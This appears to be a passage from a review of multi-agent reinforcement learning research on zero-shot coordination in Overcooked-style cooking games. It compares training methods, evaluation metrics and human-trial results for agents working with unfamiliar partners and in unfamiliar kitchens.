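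State augmentation left the average cross-play score below zero in all four of these layouts, which is good evidence that familiarity with more situations is not enough there. But in Demo Cook Simple, it raised cross-play from 36 to 112, much more than Other-Play did, so unfamiliar situations seem to cause much of the trouble. This makes sense because an onion in the pot shows what the soup is without any code.

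Other-Play did better than self-play when paired with strangers in every layout, but in the first four it mainly turned losses into scores near zero. It discourages agents from using codes that strangers would misread, but it doesn't give them another way to communicate.

Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in four layouts, but its highest cross-play score was only 46. It also had some of the smallest gaps between self-play and cross-play, largely because its agents scored so little in self-play. In Demo Cook Simple, they averaged 22 points with their own copies and 1 with strangers. An agent that never serves soup has no gap, so interpreting a gap requires both scores. Gessler and colleagues note that they trained each of these agents with a fairly small group of partners, and that a larger group might have helped.

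### Progress in the original layouts

State Blocking, Kang and colleagues' method, gives an agent more varied practice without using states from its future partners. It picks a state that has come up in training and teaches a practice partner to avoid it, by changing the partner's reward from r to

r − α / (d + ε).

Here d is the distance between the new state and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that loses points for holding an onion at the top of the ring has to find another way to make soup.

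The main agent plays half of its training games with such partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the normal reward and isn't told which state is blocked. Blocking some states, such as picking up a plate, would make the task almost impossible, so the method estimates how much each blocked state lowers the expected score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play agents: self-play / cross-play | State Blocking: self-play / cross-play | Remaining gap |
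|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 257 / 256 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 333 / 316 | 17 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 193 / 160 | 33 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 246 / 168 | 78 |

The Coordination Ring result partly counters the objection to state augmentation, because these agents worked together almost as well as with their own copies, despite having no access to one another's games. Counter Circuit remains difficult. Its gap is 78, compared with the 44 that Gessler and colleagues reported, although the cross-play score is higher.

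Kang and colleagues used tests of cross-play scores to choose the penalty and the number of blocked states for each layout, which probably makes their method look somewhat better than it is. Their ordinary self-play agents also used the low entropy coefficient that Forkel and colleagues found to be bad for cross-play, so raising it alone might have produced part of the improvement.

The study also provides evidence on whether training with any erratic partner is enough, as the rival explanation of the 2019 results implied. As one comparison, Kang and colleagues trained an agent with a partner that acted at random 30% of the time. Cross-play scores rose from 10 to 105 in Forced Coordination and from 41 to 98 in Coordination Ring, but only from 32 to 38 in Counter Circuit. A partner's random mistakes seem to help in some kitchens, but in others an agent seems to need practice with partners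 that work in a different but sensible way.

Kang and colleagues also tested their agents with 40 people, who each played one-minute games in all five layouts with agents from seven training methods. The participants didn't know which method had produced their partner. The State Blocking agents scored highest in every layout. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork.

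### Partners who are out of sight

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a different difficulty, which arises when an agent's limited view keeps it from seeing its partner. Their method, PIP, has two parts.

The first is a program that learns from recorded games and then generates varied practice partners. If it learned only from what one cook could see, two styles of play might look alike because the moments that distinguish them happened out of view. Yang and colleagues therefore train a "teacher" version on everything either cook could see. They then train a "student" version, which has only one cook's view, to describe playing styles as the teacher does.

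The second part tracks the partner. One network estimates where the partner is now and where it will be. It learns to spread its estimate over the squares the partner could have reached since it was last in view. Another network predicts the partner's next few actions and its longer-term habits. During training, the researchers use the partner's true positions and actions to correct these predictions, but during play the agent has only its own observations.

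Yang and colleagues tested PIP in Burrito, another cooking game, with a seven-by-seven view and 12 partners that the agents had not met:

| Layout | PIP | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249 | 166 |
| Hallway | 78 | 62 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 24 |
| Ring | 126 | 77 |

In a version of Counter Circuit with a five-by-five view, PIP scored 402, compared with 350 and 326 for two other methods. These scores can't be compared with those in the earlier tables because the partners and settings differ.

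The advantage seems to come from keeping track of the partner. When the researchers stopped the agent from using its predictions to choose actions, its score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight. In the Open layout, adding either the better practice partners or the predictions raised the score from 163 to a little over 180, and adding both raised it to 249. In a test with 66 people, participants scored higher with PIP than with two other agents and most often ranked it the easiest to work with.

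This is progress on one of the difficulties that OvercookedV2 introduced, but Yang and colleagues did not use its new layouts. In their version of Counter Circuit, neither cook has to tell the other the recipe, so the agents don't need a shared code. They also report no self-play scores for comparison, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### Hidden recipes

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), reports results on one of the new layouts, Demo Cook Simple. Their method, MATE, adds a signal to Other-Play. Each agent sends its partner a map of how much weight its neural network gives to different parts of the scene. Training rewards the agents for focusing on objects that matter to the task and on those their partner will attend to next.

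Much of the improvement in this layout came from a simpler change. Gessler and colleagues had placed each agent's limited view inside a frame the size of the whole kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues instead centred the view on the agent. The table compares cross-play scores in the two studies:

| Training method | View within a kitchen-sized frame | View centred on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | 104 |
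| Other-Play | 47 | 117 |
| State augmentation | 112 | Not tested |
| Self-play with a high entropy coefficient | Not tested | 125 |
| MATE | Not tested | 132 |

Benintendi and colleagues explain that the old frame let agents form conventions about fixed places in the kitchen, even when the ingredients were swapped. A large part of the 2025 gap in this layout therefore came from how the researchers presented the scene.

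MATE has the highest score, but it leads Other-Play by only 15 points, with standard errors of 3 for MATE and 11 for Other-Play. Its self-play score was 143, compared with 168 for ordinary self-play agents, so its gap is small partly because it does less well with familiar partners. MATE also needs both agents to send a map of their attention, which a person or another kind of program would not do. The researchers tested it only with other MATE agents.

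The Grounded Coordination and Test-Time layouts remain much further from a solution, and none of these three 2026 studies tested them. The Cat-Dog game suggests that a high entropy coefficient could fail when sending a reliable signal greatly reduces the reward. Suppose Alice gives up points to show Bob the animal, but he still names the wrong one with probability p because training keeps his choices random. With a deduction of 3 points, showing the animal earns 7 − 20p on average, which beats the 1 point for dropping out as long as p is below 30%. With a deduction of 8, it earns 2 − 20p, and p must be below 5%. When Forkel and colleagues raised the deduction to 8, agents trained with enough randomness to avoid arbitrary codes learned to drop out.

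Agents can't get a reliable signal in the Test-Time layouts, so they have to learn a code from their partner during the game. In the harder of the two layouts, the best cross-play score is 23 points, achieved by Fictitious Co-Play, while self-play agents that already share a code score 194.

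## What does the average score leave out?

All the results so far are counts of soups or steps. These counts depend on how well each agent cooks, how fast it acts, whether its habits happen to suit its partner's, and how well the two coordinate. Researchers built the kitchens to test coordination, but a team score doesn't separate it from the other three factors.

In Cramped Room, for example, one full-speed cook can score 200 points even if its partner stands in a spare corner for the whole game. Two cooks that take three times as long for every move could each serve 5 soups alone. If they share the work by the routine that gives full-speed cooks 13 soups, they serve about 7, for 140 points, which is 60 points fewer than the pair in which only one cook works.

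One correction is to subtract what the better cook could have scored alone:

gain = J(team) − max[ J(cook 1 alone), J(cook 2 alone) ]

The fast cook's team gains nothing, while the slow pair gains 40 points. The correction is less useful in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. Either cook would score zero alone, so the pair's whole score counts as gain, however clumsily they share the work.

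### Speed, luck and working alone

Speed matters most when a program plays with a person. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, fitted a simulated cook to recordings of people and found that it had to pause on about 60% of steps to match them. A program that never pauses therefore takes about two and a half actions for each one the person takes. Some later studies remove this advantage. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a trial that slowed the agents to the average person's speed.

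An agent's average score depends partly on luck in which partners it is tested with. Suppose half of all agents walk clockwise round a ring and half anticlockwise, and that a pair scores 200 if they agree and 40 if they don't. The average is 120, which no pair scores. A test with only three partners has a one-in-eight chance of picking three that all walk the same way as the agent. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can expose this kind of luck, but an agent that does everything itself may also have a small gap.

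Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, argue that high scores with trained agents typically come from the agent working independently. They built a kitchen where soups with mixed ingredients earn more but require the cooks to pass ingredients over a central counter. Two scripted cooks scored 306 when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients, although passing took extra time. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored about as much as the separate cooks, and people who played with them did little better. Without the 408 for comparison, a reader would have no reason to suspect from a score near 306 that the agents had failed to cooperate. Paleja and colleagues suspect that these agents learn to rely on themselves because about a third of their practice partners act at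 random.

They also played Coordination Ring with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had released. When the person tried to pass ingredients over the middle counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. When the person gave up passing and both cooks carried their own ingredients clockwise, the team scored 40. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

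Some kitchens offer little reward for better coordination. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compares plain self-play agents with agents trained to influence their teammates, in familiar conditions. In two-player Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, the self-play agents had the highest score, 801, compared with 776 for the agents trained to influence their teammates.

### Testing particular situations

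An average also hides rare failures. If an agent usually scores 200 but scores nothing in one game in 100, when an unusual situation comes up, its average falls only to 198. Knott and colleagues first tried testing agents with people, but the players differed so much that only a very large study would have given clear results.

They turned to unit tests, which programmers use to check that software handles unusual inputs correctly. Each test puts the agent in a chosen situation where the sensible action is obvious to a person, then checks whether the agent takes it within a time limit. The tests fall into three groups:

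| Group | Situations | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Odd states | A finished soup or a needed object is on a counter; the agent holds the wrong object or starts in an unlikely place; the counters hold an unusual number of objects | Use the object or put it down, and otherwise play as normal |
| Odd partners | The partner blocks a dispenser, holds the same object but is closer to using it, or cannot get past the agent | Take the object from a counter instead, put its own down, or move aside |
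| Partners to remember | The partner stands still or acts at random | Notice this over time and take over the partner's jobs |

Each situation has several versions with slightly different positions, because small details that shouldn't matter can change what a trained agent does.

Knott and colleagues developed the tests in the 2019 layouts, then designed four new layouts in case the method worked only in the originals. Bottleneck has a corridor that fits one cook at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the quickest route runs through the middle, which usually has space for only one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but hard to get around. The researchers trained each type of agent five times, ran the tests 50 times, and used the proportion of successes as the score.

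They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 partners kept out of training. Half of these partners imitated people, and the other half were versions of a hand-built planner that lists the open jobs, chooses one and moves towards it. The planner has adjustable settings for human traits such as pausing, looking ahead and stepping aside.

| Agent | Odd states | Odd partners | Partners to remember | Average reward |
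|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with its most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | Not given |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best imitator of people | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. In the two lower rows, the fitted planner earned only 8% more reward than the imitator but passed almost four times as many of the odd-state tests, a difference that the average reward doesn't show.

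The planner scores highly partly because the same researchers decided what counts as sensible in both the planner and the tests. Its 75% in the last group is more revealing, because it has no memory apart from a rule for getting unstuck. A cook that does whatever job is open will cover for a partner who has stopped, without recognising that the partner has stopped. These tests therefore partly measure the ability to cook alone. The odd-state tests do so by design, since their right answer hardly depends on the partner.

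Knott and colleagues also left out situations with more than one reasonable answer. If a soup needs both an onion and a plate and both cooks are empty-handed, the agent could fetch either, depending on its partner's style. Cooks most need to coordinate in these situations, so the tests are better at finding senseless behaviour than at measuring whether two cooks can agree.

### Starting training from human games

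Knott and colleagues suspected that their agents saw too narrow a range of states in training, because an agent that has found a good routine has no reason to explore. In their main experiment, they started each training game from a state drawn at random from recorded games by pairs of people, instead of from the usual opening position. They had 28 to 31 of these recordings for each new layout.

This raised scores on both the odd-state and odd-partner tests, averaged over the four layouts. The average reward stayed level for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners, so a researcher looking only at reward would have seen no reason to make the change. In Center Pots, however, the human starts lowered the odd-partner scores of agents trained with a planner.

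A loss of reward doesn't seem inevitable. State augmentation, a similar method that Gessler and colleagues used later, raised average scores in the harder layouts. They used different agents and tests, though, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Training with 20 imitators instead of one improved both the reward and the test scores. Training with 10 imitators and 10 planners raised the reward further but left the test scores about the same. The extra reward came entirely from Bottleneck. The partners used to measure the reward were also half imitators and half planners, so the agents may have earned more because they had trained with similar partners.

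The 65% figure reflects the training methods of 2021 and is not a limit on current agents. Later work has also automated part of the search for difficult situations. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes a program that calculates which changes to the objects in the starting kitchen should harm an agent most, then combines the worst of them. These experiments test unusual kitchen states, but one agent controls both cooks, so they don't test how an agent handles an unusual partner.

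### Choosing the test partners

Knott and colleagues trained with a mixed group of partners that resembled the test partners, much as Carroll and colleagues' imitator resembled their proxy human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed *ZSC-Eval* to reduce this problem. It generates many partners with different preferences and keeps a varied selection.

They give each candidate partner its own reward,

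r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where r is the reduced or full game reward, each φ records whether an event has happened, such as picking up an onion, and each w is the partner's liking for that event. Picking up an onion from the dispenser, for example, can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points to it. At most three events have a non-zero weight, which rules out very strange behaviour. The partner trains alongside a second agent that receives only the normal reward and learns to work with it. This second agent approximates the partner's best response, meaning the policy that scores highest with that partner.

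*ZSC-Eval* selects partners by how much their best responses differ. A cook that refuses to fetch plates and one that refuses to deliver soup behave differently, but both may need a teammate that does the plating and serving. Testing an agent with both would then add little. The method describes each best response by a list of event counts, θ, and compares every pair:

Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

It looks for the group whose table K has the largest determinant. For two lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their similarity. It is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The researchers chose up to 30 partners per layout from up to 194 candidates. They included half-trained versions to vary the level of skill.

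They also replaced the average score with best-response proximity, which divides an agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Weak partner | Strong partner | Average score | Average proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 60 | 200 | 130 | 1.00 |
| Agent A | 54 | 120 | 87 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 30 | 150 | 90 | 0.63 |

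Agent B has the higher average because strong partners supply most of the points, while A comes closer to what each partner makes possible. *ZSC-Eval* averages only the middle half of the ratios to limit the effect of extreme results. The researchers found that existing methods did worse on this measure with expert partners than with moderate ones. Proximity corrects for the partner's skill but not for the agent's own, so a poor cook scores low even if it coordinates well.

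To check their partners against people, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected valid results from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in two layouts. This is how five of the training methods ranked in Counter Circuit:

| Test partners | Hidden-utility Self-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
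| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| *ZSC-Eval* partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Proxy humans | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. COLE, a method that keeps expanding its group of practice partners, came first with self-play agents and fourth with people. Anyone who tested only with self-play agents would have picked the wrong method for working with people in this kitchen.

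The evidence that *ZSC-Eval* beats proxy humans is weaker, because it rests on this one layout. In Coordination Ring, the two gave the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. Hidden-utility Self-Play may also have an advantage, because it builds its practice partners from event rewards, much as *ZSC-Eval* builds its test partners. But people also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, so its success there isn't just a product of the test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which introduced Hidden-utility Self-Play, plotted games from three of the 2019 layouts and, like Liang and colleagues, found gaps in the proxies' range of play.

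Researchers still use partners of this kind. In 2026, Yang and colleagues chose 12 from 60 candidates for each of their Overcooked layouts and tested every pair in both starting positions. *PopGen* (2026) instead uses four scripted partners, including one that only loads the pot and one that only fetches a plate and serves. Such partners make it easy to see which of the remaining jobs an agent fails to take on, but few people play so rigidly. Kang and colleagues paired agents trained by different methods and found that agents from most earlier methods scored substantially lower than they did with partners trained the same way.

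### Measuring how much the cooks depend on each other

None of these tests directly measures whether one cook's actions matter to the other. The simplest approach is to record who does what. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a study in which people playing with an agent tended to deliver the dishes themselves rather than load the pot, with no visible change in the team's score. Counting each cook's contributions reveals this kind of shift in roles, but two cooks who ignore each other can also split the work evenly.

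A statistical measure called action coupling asks how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) defines it for each pair as

I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) / √[ H(Aᵢ) × H(Aⱼ) ],

where I is the information that the two agents' actions share and H is the uncertainty in each agent's actions. If two cooks step left or right equally often and always go opposite ways, the value is 1. If they choose independently, it is 0. The researchers use it only for diagnosis and still select the best training reward by the task score, so that agents can't succeed just by moving in step.

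Coupling can be high even when neither cook is watching the other, as when both follow a memorised routine, like many of the agents Tessera and colleagues tested in the original layouts. Coupling measured at each moment can also miss help that arrives late, such as an onion that one cook leaves on a counter and the other collects ten steps later.

One can detect that kind of help by tracking objects. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) similarly counts the items that foragers collected after scouts had found them. In a cooking game, one could count the onions and plates that one cook puts down and the other uses. If a cook leaves out 12 onions and its partner uses only 3, the partner is mostly ignoring the help, even if the team scores well.

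The foraging study also measures how one team's performance changes as the other becomes less reliable. In a cooking game, one could make a partner act at random on a growing share of steps. If the score stayed at 200, the main cook was not relying on its partner. A falling score is harder to interpret, because a random partner may also block the way to the pot. Comparing that score with the score when the partner stands still in a corner would help show whether it fell because the partner stopped helping or because it got in the way.

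Other benchmarks score coordination separately from the start. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) distinguishes starting a collaboration from responding to one. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which is not set in a kitchen, gives separate scores for basic competence and coordination. Some models did well at the basic tasks but did not sustain coordination, while two scored higher on coordination than on basic competence.

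Working separately may be the best strategy in some kitchens, so a low dependence score is not always a fault. Similarly, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) argues that a test can show whether agents learn what their partner is like only if the best way to play depends on the partner's hidden traits.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
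| Average team score | How much the team produces | Who produced it, and rare failures |
| Gain over the better cook alone | Whether having a partner helps | How well they share work that neither can do alone |
| Self-play/cross-play gap | Reliance on familiar partners | Agents that work alone, and habits that all the agents share |
| Unit tests | Failures in chosen situations | Situations nobody thought of or that have several good answers |
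| Best-response proximity | Points lost with a particular partner | Whether poor skill or poor coordination lost them |
| Contribution counts | Who does which job | Whether either cook took the other into account |
| Action coupling | Actions that vary together | Delayed help, and whether either cook is responding |
| Objects passed and used | Help that the partner accepts | Help without objects, such as stepping aside |
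| Score with an unreliable partner | Reliance on the partner's actions | Whether the loss comes from missing help or obstruction |

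## Does training with more varied partners and kitchens help with new ones?

An ordinary self-play agent practises with one partner in one kitchen. State augmentation and State Blocking widen the range of situations it meets there. Researchers can also train it with many partners or in many kitchens. Both approaches have improved results with new partners, including people, but agents still do very badly in kitchens with wall layouts they have never seen.

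### Many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which many later studies use for comparison. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random seeds. Keep three copies of each: the untrained beginner, the agent when it earned about half its final score, and the finished agent.
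2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with them, drawing one at random for each game.

The new agent's policy π maximises its average score with the whole group,

J_FCP(π) = (1/96) Σᵢ J(π, πᵢ),

where πᵢ is the i-th partner. Different seeds supply different conventions, and the earlier copies supply different levels of skill. Because the partners can't learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

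The weaker copies turned out to matter most. This table gives the average number of soups in 540 steps with three kinds of unfamiliar partner:

| Practice partners | Proxy human | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents with varied neural networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents and their earlier copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
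| Earlier copies and varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The number of training runs mattered less than including earlier copies of the partners. With four runs and their earlier copies, the agent made 8.4 soups with the proxy human, compared with 4.7 after practising with 32 finished agents. With 128 runs and their earlier copies it made 10.8, hardly more than with 32 runs and theirs. Earlier copies probably help because people stand still much of the time, as beginners do, and an agent that has practised only with experts has rarely seen this.

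In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across the five original layouts. Their teams delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or against an imitator of people. The last of these approaches had done best in the 2019 user study. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also moved more than the others in every layout except Forced Coordination, a sign that it got stuck less often. It used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

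Strouse and colleagues concluded that agents can learn to work with people without human data. But their comparison was not a strong test of human data, because the imitator of human play learned from half of five recorded games per layout, less than half as many as in the 2019 study. In the harder of Liang and colleagues' two kitchens, an agent trained with an imitator beat Fictitious Co-Play.

A group of 96 partners also leaves many styles of play uncovered. Liang and colleagues therefore built a program, GAMMA, that generates new partners. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder summarises a recorded game as a short list of numbers, z, which stands for a cook's style. The decoder takes z and the game so far, and gives the probability of the cook's next action. Training lowers

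−Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history) + β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first part penalises the networks for giving a low probability to the action aₜ that the cook took. The second penalises the encoder if its estimate of the style, q, is far from a standard bell curve, N(0, I), and β sets the size of this penalty. As a result, a z drawn at random from the bell curve usually gives a plausible cook. The main agent plays each practice game with a newly drawn partner, including some whose style falls between those of recorded cooks.

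The recordings can come from programs, people or both. To make the partners more like people, Liang and colleagues train the generator on games between programs, then adjust it with a small set of human games. They find the average z of the human games and draw new styles from near it.

Eighty people played with the agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. In the harder kitchen, agents that practised directly with a Maximum Entropy Population, a group trained to behave in varied ways, scored 64 points with people, while those that practised with partners generated from the same group scored 88. Sampling partners' playing styles from around the human average worked best, beating the strongest existing method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in the harder kitchen.

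The generator is limited by the recorded games it learns from. In the harder kitchen, one source group never made tomato soup. Agents trained with partners generated from that group never learned to make it either, and they did badly with people. A generator that learned only from human games raised the score in just one of the two kitchens.

### Many kitchens

An agent that has learned to work with many partners can still fail in a new kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by Fictitious Co-Play in single layouts, then tested them in 100 rearranged kitchens, where the agents scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned sequences such as "go to the third square from the left and interact" instead of how to make soup.

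Their own method instead trains one agent in self-play, with no variety of partners, but changes the kitchen from game to game. They use a small game to show why this might help with strangers. Two agents earn points when they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, one pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair may learn the opposite. A red agent from the first pair and a blue agent from the second will then both go up. If the squares and starting places keep changing, no memorised route works, so each agent has to respond to where everything is. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with strangers in an arrangement they had never seen; a player that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955.

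For the cooking game, a program generates each kitchen as follows:

1. It picks one of the five original layouts and removes everything but the walls and counters.
2. It puts onions, plates, a pot and a serving point in random places that a cook can reach.
3. It adds a second set of these objects and places the two cooks.
4. It turns some kitchens by 90 degrees, and discards any whose objects match a test layout.

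The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Jha and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at their top speed of 10 million steps a minute.

In the five original layouts, these agents averaged 130.5 points in cross-play. Agents trained in those layouts scored lower, whether they were trained by self-play, by Fictitious Co-Play or by E3T, a method that makes the practice partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. Training for another 100 million steps in one original layout raised the cross-play score there but lowered it in newly generated kitchens.

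Jha and colleagues also ran a trial with 80 people, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Teams with the cross-environment agent, which had not trained in the test kitchen, significantly outscored teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had. Teams with the E3T agent, which had also trained there, scored highest.

### Kitchens with new walls

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test. Agents never see the test layouts or their floor plans during training. Each training kitchen has 1 to 15 walls and one or two of each object, anywhere on the grid. The researchers then test the agents in unfamiliar kitchens, first with familiar partners and then with new ones.

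Placing everything at random wastes training time, since about a quarter of the kitchens are impossible to cook in. The researchers therefore tried three layout curricula, methods that choose training kitchens to suit what the agent still has to learn. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) returns to kitchens where the agent seems to have room to improve. ACCEL makes small changes to such kitchens. PAIRED trains a second program to design kitchens, and rewards it when one of two learners does much better than the other in the same kitchen. The designer gets no reward for an impossible kitchen, because both learners fail.

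The table gives average scores in self-play:

| How the training kitchens were chosen | Five original layouts | 32 further test layouts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Training in the five test layouts themselves | 216.8 | – |

Even with the best curriculum, agents produced less than one soup per game in the original layouts. These are self-play scores, so unfamiliar partners can't explain the poor results. With new partners, the PAIRED agents often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random. They had most trouble in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues suspect that the curricula had drifted towards open, simple kitchens. PAIRED's score also depended heavily on the neural network, falling from 13.1 to 0.5 with a more ordinary one.

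In a later version of the paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues criticise cross-environment cooperation for taking its walls from the layouts used in the test. In a preliminary check, they retrained agents with this method and put them in the 32 further layouts, where the agents averaged 0.46 points. The criticism is fair, because Jha and colleagues' agents had practised with the same walls and so learned to handle only new arrangements of objects. The finding about new partners still holds, since changing only the objects was enough to improve cross-play. But neither study produced an agent that could cook well in a kitchen with new walls.

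### Varying both at once

Agents trained on varied layouts can still form arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with changing goal positions handled new positions well, but did much worse with a stranger than with a familiar partner. Seeing where the goals are doesn't tell an agent which one a stranger will choose. Agents trained across many kitchens also developed different conventions. From the same corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

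Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, but failed. When they added E3T's partly random partners to their changing kitchens, the cross-play score in the original layouts dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. They thought handling the extra noise would require larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, uses trained partners in place of random ones. They train a group of self-play agents across generated kitchens and save copies of each agent from early, middle and late in training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. Six of these agents, with three copies each, become the practice partners. The main agent then trains with them for 3 billion steps while the kitchen keeps changing.

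The agent also has to predict the next state of the kitchen from what it has seen so far and its own action. Training maximises

J(π) − λL,

where J(π) is the average score over all the kitchens and partners, L is the prediction error and λ sets how much the error counts. If the partner is about to put an onion in the pot, the agent can predict the next state correctly only by anticipating that move. The researchers found that cross-play scores fell clearly when they removed this part.

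In simulation, the new agents had the highest average cross-play score in the five original layouts, which they had not trained in. They did best in 100 newly generated kitchens, where every agent trained in a single layout failed. They also had the highest average score with proxy humans.

In the human trial, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 73 people to one of two layouts, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Across both layouts combined, teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other five, including the cross-environment agent and the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Participants also rated the new agent the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

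The agent appears to estimate how skilled its partner is. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent puts its onion in the nearer pot, apparently because the partner is likely to add the last one. With a weaker partner, it tends to go to the upper pot and finish that soup itself. When the partners were people, the agent's internal estimate of their skill loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

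It is less clear which part of the method produced the gain with people. The practice partners were about as varied as Fictitious Co-Play's and less varied than those of CoMeDi, a method that deliberately trains partners with different conventions. The three groups scored 0.30, 0.31 and 0.43 respectively on a measure that is zero when all partners act alike. The cross-environment agent in the trial had neither varied partners nor the prediction task, so comparing against it can't separate their effects. The training kitchens also came from Jha and colleagues' generator, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues' criticism about familiar walls applies too.

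### Learning from recent games

The methods so far try to prepare an agent for anyone it might meet. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, instead designed an agent that adapts to its current partner. CooT is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It takes in the last five games with the partner and the current situation, and predicts what that partner's ideal teammate would do next. It adapts by taking in new games, while the network itself stays the same during play.

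To train CooT, the researchers created 36 partners, each with its own event rewards, as in Hidden-utility Self-Play, and trained an ideal teammate for each. CooT then learned to predict the teammates' actions from records of earlier games. It starts with no record of games with a new partner, and its scores rose over about the first 15 games. When the researchers swapped one partner for another, CooT took one to six games to recover. It did worse when given more than five past games, perhaps because the older ones no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

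Across five layouts, CooT averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 56.2 for Hidden-utility Self-Play, the best of the established methods for training with varied partners. These test partners resembled the practice partners, which probably favoured both methods. In a trial with 36 people in Coordination Ring, the ranking was quite different:

| Agent | Points with simulated partners | Points with people | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptability | People who chose it as best |
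|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Plain imitator of the ideal teammates | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Hidden-utility Self-Play scored highest with simulated partners and lowest with people in the same kitchen. In the *ZSC-Eval* trial, it ranked first with people in Counter Circuit, so its success seems to depend on the layout or on how the researchers trained it. With people, CooT beat the second-best agent by about 10 points, or half a soup per game, which is close to the ±9.5 margin on CooT's own average. The preference for CooT is clearer, since half the participants chose it from the four agents.

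### How people change during a trial

Unlike proxy humans, people keep adapting over a trial, as two small studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* show. In one, 23 people each played 20 games in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent. In the other, 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. The human pairs improved steadily, while the human-agent teams' scores did not change significantly.

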